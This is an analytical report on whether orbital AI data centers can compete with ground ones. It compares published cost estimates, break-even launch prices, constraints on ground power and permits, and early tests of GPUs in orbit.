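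Nvidia has reduced the mass of one part of an orbital data center, the computing system. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) put the system at one-third the size and weight of the ground rack. If a ground rack weighed 1.5 tonnes and drew 200 kilowatts (illustrative figures, not Nvidia's), the lighter system would save 5 kg per kilowatt. For 1 GW, that would cut launch costs by $7.5 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, or $0.5 billion at $100.

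### What free electricity is worth

Supporters of orbital data centers usually begin with free solar power. A 1 GW data center running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical price for a large customer, the bill is:

8.76 million MWh × $60 = $526 million a year

This is about 1% of the $50 billion cost of building the ground data center, and would cover only about a tenth of the $5 billion a year that an orbital data center still has to save at Jones's threshold. Cooling raises the bill somewhat, but not enough to change the result.

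Nor can free power pay for launch at today's prices. BNP Paribas's lowest launch estimate, $30 billion, equals 57 years of electricity, and the satellites may last five. To find the launch price that the savings could cover, divide the value of the electricity over the satellite's life by its mass:

$0.06 per kWh × 8,760 hours × 5 years ÷ 20 kg = $131 per kg

The break-even launch price is $263 per kilogram for Musk's satellite and $66 for Turyshev's. If electricity cost 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times as much, the break-even price for a 20 kg satellite would be about $550. All of these prices are well below $1,500, and at any of them there would be no money left to build the satellite.

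Getting power sooner is a better argument for orbital data centers than getting it free. If a company owns $25.6 billion of computing hardware with a five-year life, each year without electricity wastes about $5.1 billion of the hardware's value, nearly ten times the yearly power bill. In practice, the company would delay buying the hardware and lose a year's profit instead, which could be more or less than $5.1 billion.

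However, launching data centers is currently too expensive and too slow for this argument to work. Based on the $5.1 billion figure, a $30 billion launch bill would be worth paying only if it avoided almost six years of waiting, and many ground operators can get power sooner by generating their own. Bain estimated that 1 GW would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, about six times as many as SpaceX attempted in 2025. If Starship could carry 150 tonnes per flight and fly often, 20,000 tonnes would take about 133 flights. The argument for speed therefore depends on Starship almost as much as the argument for low cost does.

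### Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram

The most widely quoted threshold, a launch price of $200 per kilogram, comes from comparing launch costs with electricity bills. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini as their model satellite. It weighs 575 kg, or 20.5 kg for each of its estimated 28 kilowatts. At $200 per kilogram and a five-year life, launching each kilowatt costs about $810 a year, while American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, including cooling. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch cost is $14,700 a year.

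The Google team considered $810 roughly comparable with ground power because it falls within the range. That range is wide, so an operator paying $570 would break even at about $140 per kilogram, and one paying $3,000 at about $730. The team wrote that its comparison was not a full economic analysis. It omits the cost of building the satellites, and the Starlink satellite it uses carries communications equipment instead of racks of AI chips.

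Altman Solon wrote that Google "independently identifies" $200 per kilogram as the point of parity, and adopted the same figure. Google's paper describes $200 as a number that SpaceX and others already cited often, so its support for the figure is not fully independent.

Google's paper gives two reasons to think launch could become that cheap. The first is that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If the price kept falling at that rate from about $1,800 per kilogram for the Falcon Heavy rocket, it would reach $200 around 2035, after SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tonnes. Starship would have to fly about 180 times a year on average to launch that much by then. If SpaceX launched 104,000 tonnes instead, the price would be about $300.

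The other reason is a calculation from Starship's planned size and parts. It puts SpaceX's cost at about $460 per kilogram if each rocket flies once, $60 if its parts fly ten times and $15 if they fly 100 times. The extrapolation from past prices is the weaker of the two because it treats Starship as a continuation of smaller rockets and, according to the paper, its result depends heavily on the starting point.

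### Three academic papers

Turyshev asked how much an operator can afford to spend on each kilogram of satellite. A ground data center without its chips costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the lower figure allows:

$10,000 ÷ 40 kg = $250 per kg

The higher figure allows $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. At SpaceX's published price of $74 million for up to 22,000 kg, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram, which is 3.4 times that allowance and 13.5 times the lower one.

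Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations reduces the allowance by another $25 per kilogram. Communications costs depend on how much data the workload moves. At one of Turyshev's example prices, just under a cent per gigabyte, relaying data for a job that moves 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour would cost about $1,000 per kilowatt each year. Text chat, at 10 megabytes per kilowatt-hour, would cost less than a dollar.

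*The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an article on a personal website, reached a similar result using a similar mass, 41.4 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost $8.28 million per megawatt and building the satellite another $8 million. The total of $16.28 million is more than the $10–14 million a typical ground building costs. To match that cost, the launch price would have to fall to between $48 and $145 per kilogram, close to the article's own range of $50–150 for wider competition with the ground.

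Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, was more optimistic about launch but much less optimistic about training. Van Berkel used Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes for 1 GW and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which gives a launch cost of $2 billion, and called this modest beside the $35–60 billion cost of a ground data center. The paper does not price the satellites. Its table of Starlink models gives 20 kg per kilowatt, which would double the launch cost.

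The training result comes from the links between satellites, which have to combine what thousands of racks learn from different text. Van Berkel estimated that the racks do about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. Eight thousand satellites in a three-dimensional grid, with today's laser links, could move 10 terabytes a second across that middle:

10 trillion bytes × 500,000 = 5 billion billion calculations per second

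Eight thousand racks on the ground would complete about 400 times as many useful calculations as the orbital racks. The orbital chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so each useful calculation would cost hundreds of times as much. Links 100 times faster, as Google proposes, would narrow the gap to about a factor of four. Van Berkel called the model crude and said a hundredfold increase in training cost was only a rough indication. Slow links matter much less for inference if each satellite can hold a complete model and answer questions by itself.

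*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) presents a method for choosing where to run a computing job. The method scores each location on qualities such as delay, reliability, energy and cost, then combines the scores using weights the user chooses. In an example based on Google's project, a ground data center scored 0.784 and an orbital one 0.675.

The paper labels its inputs hypothetical, and they make orbit cheaper, at $10 per unit of training against $12 on the ground. Ground data centers came out ahead because of other qualities, including reliability and delay. The method could help an engineer see which assumptions decide a choice, but the example's numbers are not evidence of what either option actually costs.

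### Forethought's itemized budget

Forethought estimated the cost of 1 GW of data center capacity over a five-year cycle, assuming the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in orbit and on the ground. It spread the cost of ground buildings over 20 years and the cost of satellites over five, so its comparison accounts for their different lifetimes better than BNP Paribas's does.

A ground data center connected to the grid costs $37.6 billion. One that makes its own power from solar panels and gas costs $36.8 billion, and one that relies on solar panels and large batteries costs $42.5 billion. The orbital version costs $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The $100 and $50 cases also assume lighter computers and better cooling, so cheaper launches don't account for the whole drop in cost.

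By Forethought's figures, the launch price at which orbital solar power breaks even depends heavily on the ground power source it replaces. A Starlink-type array costs $1,198 per kilowatt of continuous power and weighs 17.6 kg, including spare area to offset five years of aging. With launch at $250 per kilogram, the total is about $5,590, the same as Forethought's estimate for solar panels with gas backup on the ground. The break-even launch price is about $1,090 per kilogram compared with ground solar panels and batteries alone, which cost $20,307, but only $81 compared with five years of grid electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour.

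Forethought expects an orbital data center to lose 9% of its computing power a year, based on failures in a large cluster that Meta ran on the ground. The loss would reach 38% after five years, so Forethought added 38% to the cost of launch and all other non-chip hardware. Turyshev's formula would add about 25% for the same loss rate, because it counts the work that most chips do before they fail.

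The budget assumes much cheaper satellites than BNP Paribas's figures imply. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, everything except computing hardware comes to $9.4 billion, including launch and the allowance for failures. If the computing hardware costs the same, BNP Paribas's figures leave about $24 billion for the satellites alone. Forethought expects SpaceX-style mass production and cheap commercial solar cells, and its conclusion that orbital data centers can cost less than ground ones at $100 per kilogram depends on both.

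### The consulting firms

BCG's *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026) estimates total costs over 20 years at $660–750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230–300 million on the ground, making orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. It assumes that engineers have solved the technical and manufacturing problems.

Launch accounts for about a fifth of BCG's orbital cost, so orbit would still be about twice as expensive as the ground even if launches were free. GPUs account for about half, or $330–375 million per megawatt, which is more than the total cost per megawatt of a ground data center, including 20 years of electricity. BCG must therefore assume that the orbital operator buys far more chips than the ground operator, presumably because a failure can mean retiring a whole satellite. The launch costs also suggest frequent replacement, because at BCG's launch price of $1,500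 per kilogram, or $30 billion per gigawatt, a fifth of the total would cover launching four or five complete sets of satellites over 20 years.

If launch costs fall by 67% and satellite weight falls by half, BCG expects orbital data centers to cost 1.8 times as much as ground data centers at a 30% satellite failure rate, and 1.5 times as much at a 10% rate. In its most favorable case, which assumes that Starship fully succeeds and the failure rate is 5%, orbital data centers would still cost 10% more.

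BCG nevertheless expects orbital data centers to take 10–15% of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240–320 billion a year. By far the largest group of customers in its forecast would run jobs that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk. This part of the forecast is weak. Jobs that can wait could run in orbit, but they could also run at a remote site on Earth with cheap power, so being able to wait doesn't give customers a reason to pay 50% more. Other customers in the forecast, such as governments that want to keep data out of foreign networks, have a better reason to pay extra.

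Bain estimated a smaller cost disadvantage for orbit, with a 100-megawatt constellation costing about 50% more per kilowatt today than a ground facility. It said costs could begin to favor orbit by the mid-2030s, but only if launch prices fall to $50–100 per kilogram and a next-generation GPU rack weighs about half as much as current designs. Kyber Galaxy apparently meets the weight target.

Bain's estimate is optimistic in large part because it puts today's launch cost at $600 per kilogram. With 23 tonnes on each Falcon 9, that is about $14 million a flight, less than a fifth of the published price. Bain is probably estimating what a launch costs SpaceX, which is the right figure for Starmind but not for a startup. Bain's 1,000 launches per gigawatt imply 23 kg per kilowatt, so using BCG's $1,500 per kilogram would add about $21 billion per gigawatt.

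Bain also wrote that placing 100 megawatts in orbit would cost more than the computing hardware. But its figures imply a launch cost of about $1.4 billion, less than the $2.6 billion that Forethought estimates for hardware. Bain must be assuming cheaper hardware or counting more than launch.

Altman Solon said that, to be viable, orbital data centers would need a launch price of about $200 per kilogram or less and a satellite "shell" of no more than about 20 kg per kilowatt. The shell includes solar panels, radiators and shielding, but not the computers. The firm expected the first potentially viable services between 2029 and 2035, at launch prices of $200–500 per kilogram, and broader competition with ground data centers only after 2035. It also suggested that SpaceX could add computers to Starlink satellites it was already launching. That would make a small amount of computing cheap, but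 adding gigawatts would require launches dedicated to data centers.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt | What it compares | Result | Launch price needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 20–21 kg (implied) | Cost of building 1 GW | $80–125 billion in orbit, $35–50 billion on the ground | Below about $300/kg |
| Turyshev | 34–59 kg | Satellite and launch with ground infrastructure, without chips | Launch alone is 3.4–13.5 times the allowance | $250–1,000/kg, including building the satellite |
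| Van Berkel | 10 kg (Musk's figure) | Launch with ground construction; network speeds | Inference may be feasible; training over 100 times dearer | None calculated; assumes $200/kg |
| Thummala and Falco | Not used | Weighted scores from hypothetical inputs | Ground 0.784, orbit 0.675 | None |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 20.5 kg (a Starlink satellite) | Launch with electricity | Roughly comparable at $200/kg | About $200/kg |
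| Forethought | About 41 kg (implied by its slow scenario) | Total cost over five years | $30–48 billion in orbit, $37–43 billion on the ground | About $100/kg |
| Elbert and colleagues (BCG) | 20 kg (implied) | Total cost over 20 years | Orbit 2.5–3 times dearer now, 1.1 times at best | No break-even found |
| Bain | 23 kg (implied) | Cost per kilowatt for 100 MW | Orbit about 1.5 times dearer now | $50–100/kg |
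| Altman Solon | Up to 20 kg, without computers | Conditions for viability | Broad competition after 2035 | About $200/kg or less |

The lowest launch-price thresholds come from the estimates that count the most costs. Google gets $200 by comparing launch costs with electricity costs, while Forethought and Bain also count the satellite and get $100 or less. BNP Paribas's $300 doesn't fit this pattern, and its published figures don't show how orbit would break even at that price. Turyshev's $1,000 includes the satellite but is consistent with the pattern because it applies only where ground construction is most expensive.

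At today's prices, launch is the largest cost of an orbital data center. For a satellite of 20 kg per kilowatt, using Google's launch figure of $3,600 per kilogram instead of Bain's $600 adds $60 billion per gigawatt. Much of that gap is the difference between SpaceX's costs and its prices. The satellite's mass matters nearly as much, since at $1,500 per kilogram, going from Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt to Turyshev's 40 kg adds $45 billion per gigawatt.

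If launch fell to $100 per kilogram, the same difference in mass would change the cost by only $3 billion. The estimates would then differ mainly on the cost of satellites and ground infrastructure. *The $200/kg Threshold* puts satellites at $8 billion per gigawatt, while BNP Paribas's figures put them at about $24 billion. Turyshev's range for ground infrastructure spans $30 billion. Chip failures would also matter, especially if chips became more expensive. Investors therefore could not tell from a $100 launch price alone whether orbital data centers had become competitive.

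### Interests and untested assumptions

SpaceX and Google both plan to build orbital data centers, and SpaceX also sells launches. Google's paper is more useful than Musk's figure because it includes its calculation and limitations, while Musk gave no design that others could check. BCG, Bain and Altman Solon sell advice to companies and investors who might enter the market, and Altman Solon's article ends with a list of such services. These firms benefit when clients take orbital data centers seriously, which makes BCG's finding that they remain more expensive somewhat more credible. BNP Paribas sells research to investors, and its note covered Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which own large ground data centers.

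The academic authors have less at stake, though van Berkel disclosed consulting for Snap, a social media company. Forethought has no evident commercial interest in the outcome.

None of these estimates used failure data from a large AI computer in orbit, because nobody had yet run one there for five years. Forethought's 9% failure rate comes from computers on the ground, and BCG tested rates from 5% to 30%. In BCG's model, lowering the failure rate from 30% to 10% removes more than a third of the extra cost of orbit, so a few years of records from real satellites would improve these estimates more than another model would.

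Cost models also can't predict what SpaceX will charge. Google's team estimated that Starship might cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram after ten flights, and that customers might pay nearly $250 per kilogram if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. By Forethought's estimates, Starmind would then be cheaper than a ground data center, but an orbital data center built by a startup that buys launches from SpaceX would still be more expensive.

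## The data-center buildout on the ground

While Nvidia's partners prepare to test AI computers in orbit, technology companies are building data centers on Earth faster than ever. Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (buildings and equipment). That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

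### Spending

The four companies' spending forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion, slightly above the $700 billion projection from the rating agency Moody's quoted in STL Partners' *Can orbital data centres overcome terrestrial constraints?* Some of that money goes to things other than data centers. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending.

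Google said about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. Orbital computing could replace only the spending on data centers, since satellites need servers too.

The companies also have less cash to spare than they did in the spring. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after these investments, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. In April, Frenette expected cash-rich technology giants to follow SpaceX into orbit. By the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and both Google and Amazon planned to spend more in 2027.

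### Electricity use

Gartner (2026) forecast that the world's data centers would use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026, 26% more than in 2025. It expected AI servers to use 175 TWh of that, nearly double their 2025 use. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centers use about 2% of the total. Supplying them is difficult because they need the electricity soon and in a few places.

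Gartner expects data centers to use more than 1,200 TWh of electricity in 2030, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts 950 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA also starts from a higher figure for 2025, 485 TWh against Gartner's 447, so it expects much slower growth. It cites shortages of equipment and grid connections as a reason to doubt faster growth in the next few years.

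Gartner agrees that a lack of power now limits AI capacity, but its analyst Bill Ray called orbital data centers "peak insanity."

### Several gigawatts a month

Huang (2026), in *Transcript*, did not say exactly how many "thousands" of racks a week would supply several gigawatts a month. If each rack draws 200 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), 2,000 racks a week come to 1.7 GW a month and 3,000 to 2.6 GW.

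Nvidia's sales since then are roughly in line with the lower figure. At an assumed $5 million per rack, the latest quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion would equal sales of about 23,000 racks over the quarter, or 1.5 GW a month. Nvidia also sells other products, so the true number is lower unless racks cost less than assumed.

According to the IEA (2026), analysts estimate that the world's output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, or about 2.1 GW a month across all chip companies. Nvidia could hardly have supplied 3 GW a month unless memory makers produced more than these analysts expected.

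Huang's claim is therefore plausible at about two gigawatts if it refers only to racks, but a rack earns nothing until it is installed in a building with power. Construction is moving quickly. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. In a June presentation for the agency, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counted 21 large ones under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

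### Waiting for electricity

The case for orbit is strongest where developers face long waits. The IEA gives these estimates:

| Shortage | How long | Would a data center in orbit avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | 5 to 10 years in many places | Yes |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Yes |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Yes, except at ground stations and factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | Until at least late 2027 | No |

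Data centers are only partly to blame for the turbine shortage. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, but companies outside the United States placed nearly 60% of them, mostly for reasons other than data centers. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, about a tenth of it to power data centers directly. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year and are expanding cautiously because they remember a long period of weak demand.

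In December 2024, large customers in Texas had asked to connect 63 GW to the grid. The queue reached 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*), and 474 GW by August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Electricity demand in Texas has never exceeded 85 GW.

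Developers will not build all of the data centers in the queue for grid connections. They can apply at several sites and keep the one that gets power first, so the queue is a poor measure of demand. The extra requests still cause delays because grid engineers have to study each one.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-center connections until the state had audited the queue. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to finish by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

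The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than half the state's record demand, so many of these projects would probably have waited anyway. The audit could even help serious developers if it removes speculative requests. In September, Texas regulators softened their new connection rules, dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

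Company accounts give a better idea of how much delays reduce spending. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, a drop of only about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering data-center capacity.

### Permits, water and local opposition

Developers also need the consent of nearby residents, or at least of their elected officials. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, estimated that this opposition helped delay or block $152 billion of American projects in 2025, according to STL Partners. The estimate combines delays with cancellations and counts planned spending, some of which developers may never have been able to finance.

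In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first American city to pass a referendum restricting data centers (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). About 66% of voters supported it. City leaders must now ask voters before giving a developer tax incentives above $10 million (Washington Examiner, *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide*, 2026). The measure applies to future projects, not to the $15 billion campus already planned there for OpenAI and Oracle.

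Janesville, in the same state, put a stricter proposal on its November 3 ballot. It would require voter approval for any project above $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant, where a developer had proposed an 800-megawatt campus, according to Ballotpedia. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered that a local ban go before voters, and election officials in another Ohio county put a village's deal with a data-center company on the November ballot, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

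Attempts to stop construction across whole states have had less success:

- Legislators in at least 11 states were considering pauses in April, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026).
- Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState.
- Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. They missed the 2026 ballot and are aiming for 2027, according to Henry (2026), in *Data center ban won’t be on fall ballot*.

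In September, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data center applications. Even a local pause can matter there because the county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers.

Opposition to data centers comes from both major U.S. parties and from other countries. Ohio's Republican candidate for governor wanted data centers to pay part of their neighbors' electricity bills, and the Democratic candidate called for a conditional moratorium, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). In Johor, Malaysia, residents protested in February over data centers' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

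A data center in orbit has no neighbors and uses no local water, so it would avoid these disputes. But a developer that one town refuses can usually try another, because most governments still want the investment. At least 37 states were offering data centers tax incentives in late 2025.

### Ways to get power sooner

Many American data-center developers are trying to generate their own electricity from gas. Kauf put the planned projects at 47 GW, though the IEA found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. A site that powers itself this way needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its computers use, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough for 9–20 GW of data centers. In the United States, on-site power would cover only 6–13% of data-center growth.

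The turbine shortage limits how much time this saves. Some companies avoid it by using smaller engines or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. SpaceX, which has the largest plans for orbital data centers, also wants 4.3 GW of fuel cells in Texas. Bloom Energy would need more than two years to make that many at the rate of 2 GW a year it planned to reach in 2026.

Batteries make other power sources usable for data centers. In one case, the power draw of a group of chips training an AI model rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, much faster than a gas turbine can respond. The IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 gigawatts of longer-lasting batteries by 2030, up from about 5 gigawatts in 2025.

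Flexible demand may be the quickest remedy, because it uses power lines that already exist. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If a data center agrees to use less power during those hours, by pausing some work or switching to batteries, the utility can often connect it before upgrading the lines. Many sites also don't use all of their connection capacity. In one American study, the largest data centers used 75% of their connection capacity on average over the year, and smaller shared ones used 57%.

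Solar panels with batteries avoid both the turbine queue and most of the grid queue. The main problem is space. If panels convert 20% of sunlight and have a capacity factor of 25%, generating an average of one gigawatt takes 20 km² of panels, not counting the gaps between them or battery losses. Building a solar farm commonly takes a year or two once the developer has land and permits. Forethought estimated that a data center powered this way would cost about 13% more than one on the grid.

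Companies can also build abroad. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data center capacity in the Middle East and more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia, and Singapore is accepting applications for new data centers again after a pause that began in 2019. The war in the Middle East shows the risk of relying on one region, since attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones. Technology companies also have agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA expects the first around 2030.

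### Whether orbit would be quicker

A developer who applied for a grid connection in 2026 and waited five to ten years would get it between 2031 and 2036. If orbital data centers begin scaling in the early 2030s, as Bain expects, they would be quicker only for developers with the longest waits. Those developers could also try gas, solar power or another site. The IEA expects equipment shortages to ease after 2030, around the time orbital data centers might become available in quantity.

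Launch capacity is the tightest limit before then. Putting 1% of the world's maximum yearly supply of AI servers into orbit would mean launching 250 megawatts of hardware, or 5,000 tonnes at 20 kg per kilowatt. That would take 217 Falcon 9 launches, more than SpaceX attempted in 2025, or about 33 Starship flights.

Starship also faces bottlenecks on the ground. Bain notes that SpaceX would have to expand launch sites, factories and fuel supplies, and that regulators would have to approve some of this expansion. Residents near a launch site can object to it, just as residents of Port Washington objected to data centers.

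Factories would also have to produce about seven 100-kilowatt satellites a day to reach 250 megawatts a year. SpaceX is the only company with comparable experience. It took nearly seven years to build up its fleet of more than 9,600 Starlink satellites, which produce far less power.

Orbital data centers have one advantage in speed. Once a satellite design works and regulators have licensed the constellation, the operator can add more satellites without finding another site or persuading another town. SpaceX has applied for a million satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. However, STL Partners expects governments to regulate orbits and radio frequencies more closely as both become more crowded.

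### How many satellites would supply 1%

Gartner's forecast for 2026 can be converted into average power by dividing by the number of hours in a year:

565,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 64.5 GW

One percent of that is 645 megawatts, which would take 6,450 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. At 20 kg per kilowatt, they would weigh 12,900 tonnes, or about 560 Falcon 9 loads. If each of those 9,600 Starlink satellites produced the 28 kilowatts that Google's team estimated for the v2 mini, the whole fleet would generate 269 megawatts, a third of what the proposed Janesville campus would use.

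In March 2026, the best-documented Nvidia hardware in orbit was Starcloud's single H100, which draws up to 700 watts, and Kepler's 40 Jetson Orin modules, which draw up to about 60 watts each. Together they draw up to 3.1 kilowatts, and 645 megawatts is about 200,000 times that. The total in early December was probably still tens of kilowatts at most, because Nvidia and SpaceX did not plan to launch their first 72-GPU system until 2027. Supplying the 1% would take nearly 5,400 satellites of SpaceX's first design, which averages 120 kilowatts.

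The result depends a great deal on what the satellites are supposed to supply 1% of:

| Electricity used by | Per year | Average power | 100-kilowatt satellites for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2026 | 565 TWh | 64.5 GW | 6,450 |
| AI servers only, 2026 | 175 TWh | 20.0 GW | 2,000 |
| Growth in all data centers, 2025 to 2026 | 118 TWh | 13.5 GW | 1,350 |
| All data centers, 2030 | 1,200 TWh | 137 GW | 13,700 |

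The second row is the fairest comparison for Nvidia because the 565 TWh includes 195 TWh for ordinary servers and 195 TWh for cooling and other equipment, none of which Nvidia's GPUs would replace.

Even the largest of the 2026 figures would mean modest sales for Nvidia. At 200 kilowatts and $5 million per rack, 645 megawatts would be 3,225 racks and $16 billion, or 13 days of revenue at the latest quarterly pace. The company would have to launch its first system in 2027 and then wait for SpaceX or others to build thousands more. Over the next few years, Nvidia's results therefore depend far more on how quickly customers on the ground get power than on orbital computing. The Texas pause alone affects up to 77 times as much capacity as those 6,450 satellites would provide.

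The comparison makes orbit look better than it should in one way. Data centers must be able to meet peak demand, which Gartner puts at 132 GW this year, about twice the average. Supplying 1% of that peak would take 13,200 satellites. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) explains the difference between Gartner's peak and average figures.

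Comparing data centers by electricity use also makes orbit look worse than it would be, because new chips do much more work per joule than the older ones that still fill many data centers. Satellites with Rubin GPUs could use 1% of the electricity and do more than 1% of the work, though new chips on the ground would have the same advantage. Huang said in the keynote that better design and control of AI data centers could save "a factor of two." Nvidia sells the software that is supposed to achieve this, so the figure needs independent evidence, but a 1% improvement in ground data centers would free as much power as 6,450 satellites could supply.

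Simple AI text answers are the easiest work to move to orbit, but they use little electricity. The IEA calculated that if they replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use, so moving them all to orbit would barely relieve the grid. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Some agents exchange mostly text with their users and might run well on a satellite, while others constantly need files and software on the ground.

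## Hardware tests, contracts and licenses through December 2026

The best-documented test of a data-center GPU in space is still Starcloud-1, a satellite that carried one Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. That was four months before Nvidia announced Space-1. Since then, investors have funded orbital computing, the U.S. government has licensed up to a million satellites, and Nvidia has announced a much larger space computer than the one it previewed in March.

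### One H100 in orbit

Starcloud used its H100 in orbit to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare with NanoGPT, a teaching program, and to run Gemma, one of the AI models that Google lets anyone download. An H100 can therefore survive a rocket launch, run on solar power, lose its heat in a vacuum and still produce usable results.

The training run was tiny. In Karpathy's standard Shakespeare exercise, the model has about 10 million parameters and takes about three minutes to train on an A100, the generation before the H100. Companies train commercial models on thousands of chips for weeks. Starcloud used a single GPU, so it also couldn't test the data links between satellites, which are the hardest part of training in orbit. The Gemma test is more relevant to the business, because most proposals involve running finished models.

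To learn about reliability, engineers need a long test or a lot of chips. At the rate Google measured in its radiation tests, a chip in orbit would have a memory error serious enough to stop the run about 3.4 times a year. A single chip would therefore have about a 75% chance of getting through a month without one, even though a cluster of 10,000 such chips would stop several times an hour. Starcloud's rate could differ because its chip, shielding and orbit are different.

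Permanent failures are just as hard to measure with one chip. A single chip has a 91% chance of lasting a year if 9% of chips fail annually, as Forethought assumed, and still has a 70% chance if 30% fail. A satellite with 72 GPUs would lose about six in its first year at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one. The first large satellite could therefore give a much better estimate of the failure rate than Starcloud-1 can, if its owner publishes the results.

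### Smaller computers on working satellites

Nvidia's smaller products have a better flight record. Planet and Kepler have Jetson Orin modules in orbit, and Planet has tested the more powerful IGX Thor for a later flight.

On November 1, Nvidia still listed Space-1 among its space products, but called Jetson Orin and IGX Thor the leading hardware "for orbital compute today." Its list of orbital data center partners had grown from six in March to eight. Five of the original partners remained, and Nvidia had added Firefly Aerospace, Muon Space and the space-station company Vast. The sixth, Planet, appeared separately as a company already using Nvidia's technology to analyze images in orbit.

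A month later, Nvidia also listed five companies that build its Jetson modules into rugged computers: Aethero, Aitech, EDGX, EIZO and WOLF. It called only EDGX's computer, the Sterna, "flight-proven." It described what the others were designed for, though they may have flown too.

These flights do little to support the case for moving chatbots to orbit, because running a large AI model takes far more computing power than a Jetson Orin provides.

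### The money raised

Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, then another $250 million at $2.3 billion in August, according to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026). Investors who put in $250 million have a stronger reason to check the engineering than a journalist or columnist does. But venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up for the losses, so they can sensibly back a company they think will probably fail.

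The two rounds total $420 million. At $80 billion per gigawatt, the low end of BNP Paribas's figures, that would pay to build and launch about 5 megawatts, or 26 systems of 200 kilowatts each. Starcloud can therefore afford several demonstrations, but it would need paying customers or much more capital to operate at the scale of a large ground data center.

SpaceX filed its prospectus in May 2026 and sold $75 billion of shares in June, in what Riley called a record public offering. Orbital data centers were part of the pitch, but buyers also got a rocket company, the Starlink internet business and xAI, so the sale does not show how much investors valued the data centers alone. At BNP Paribas's lowest cost estimate, $75 billion would pay for slightly less than one gigawatt of data center capacity in orbit.

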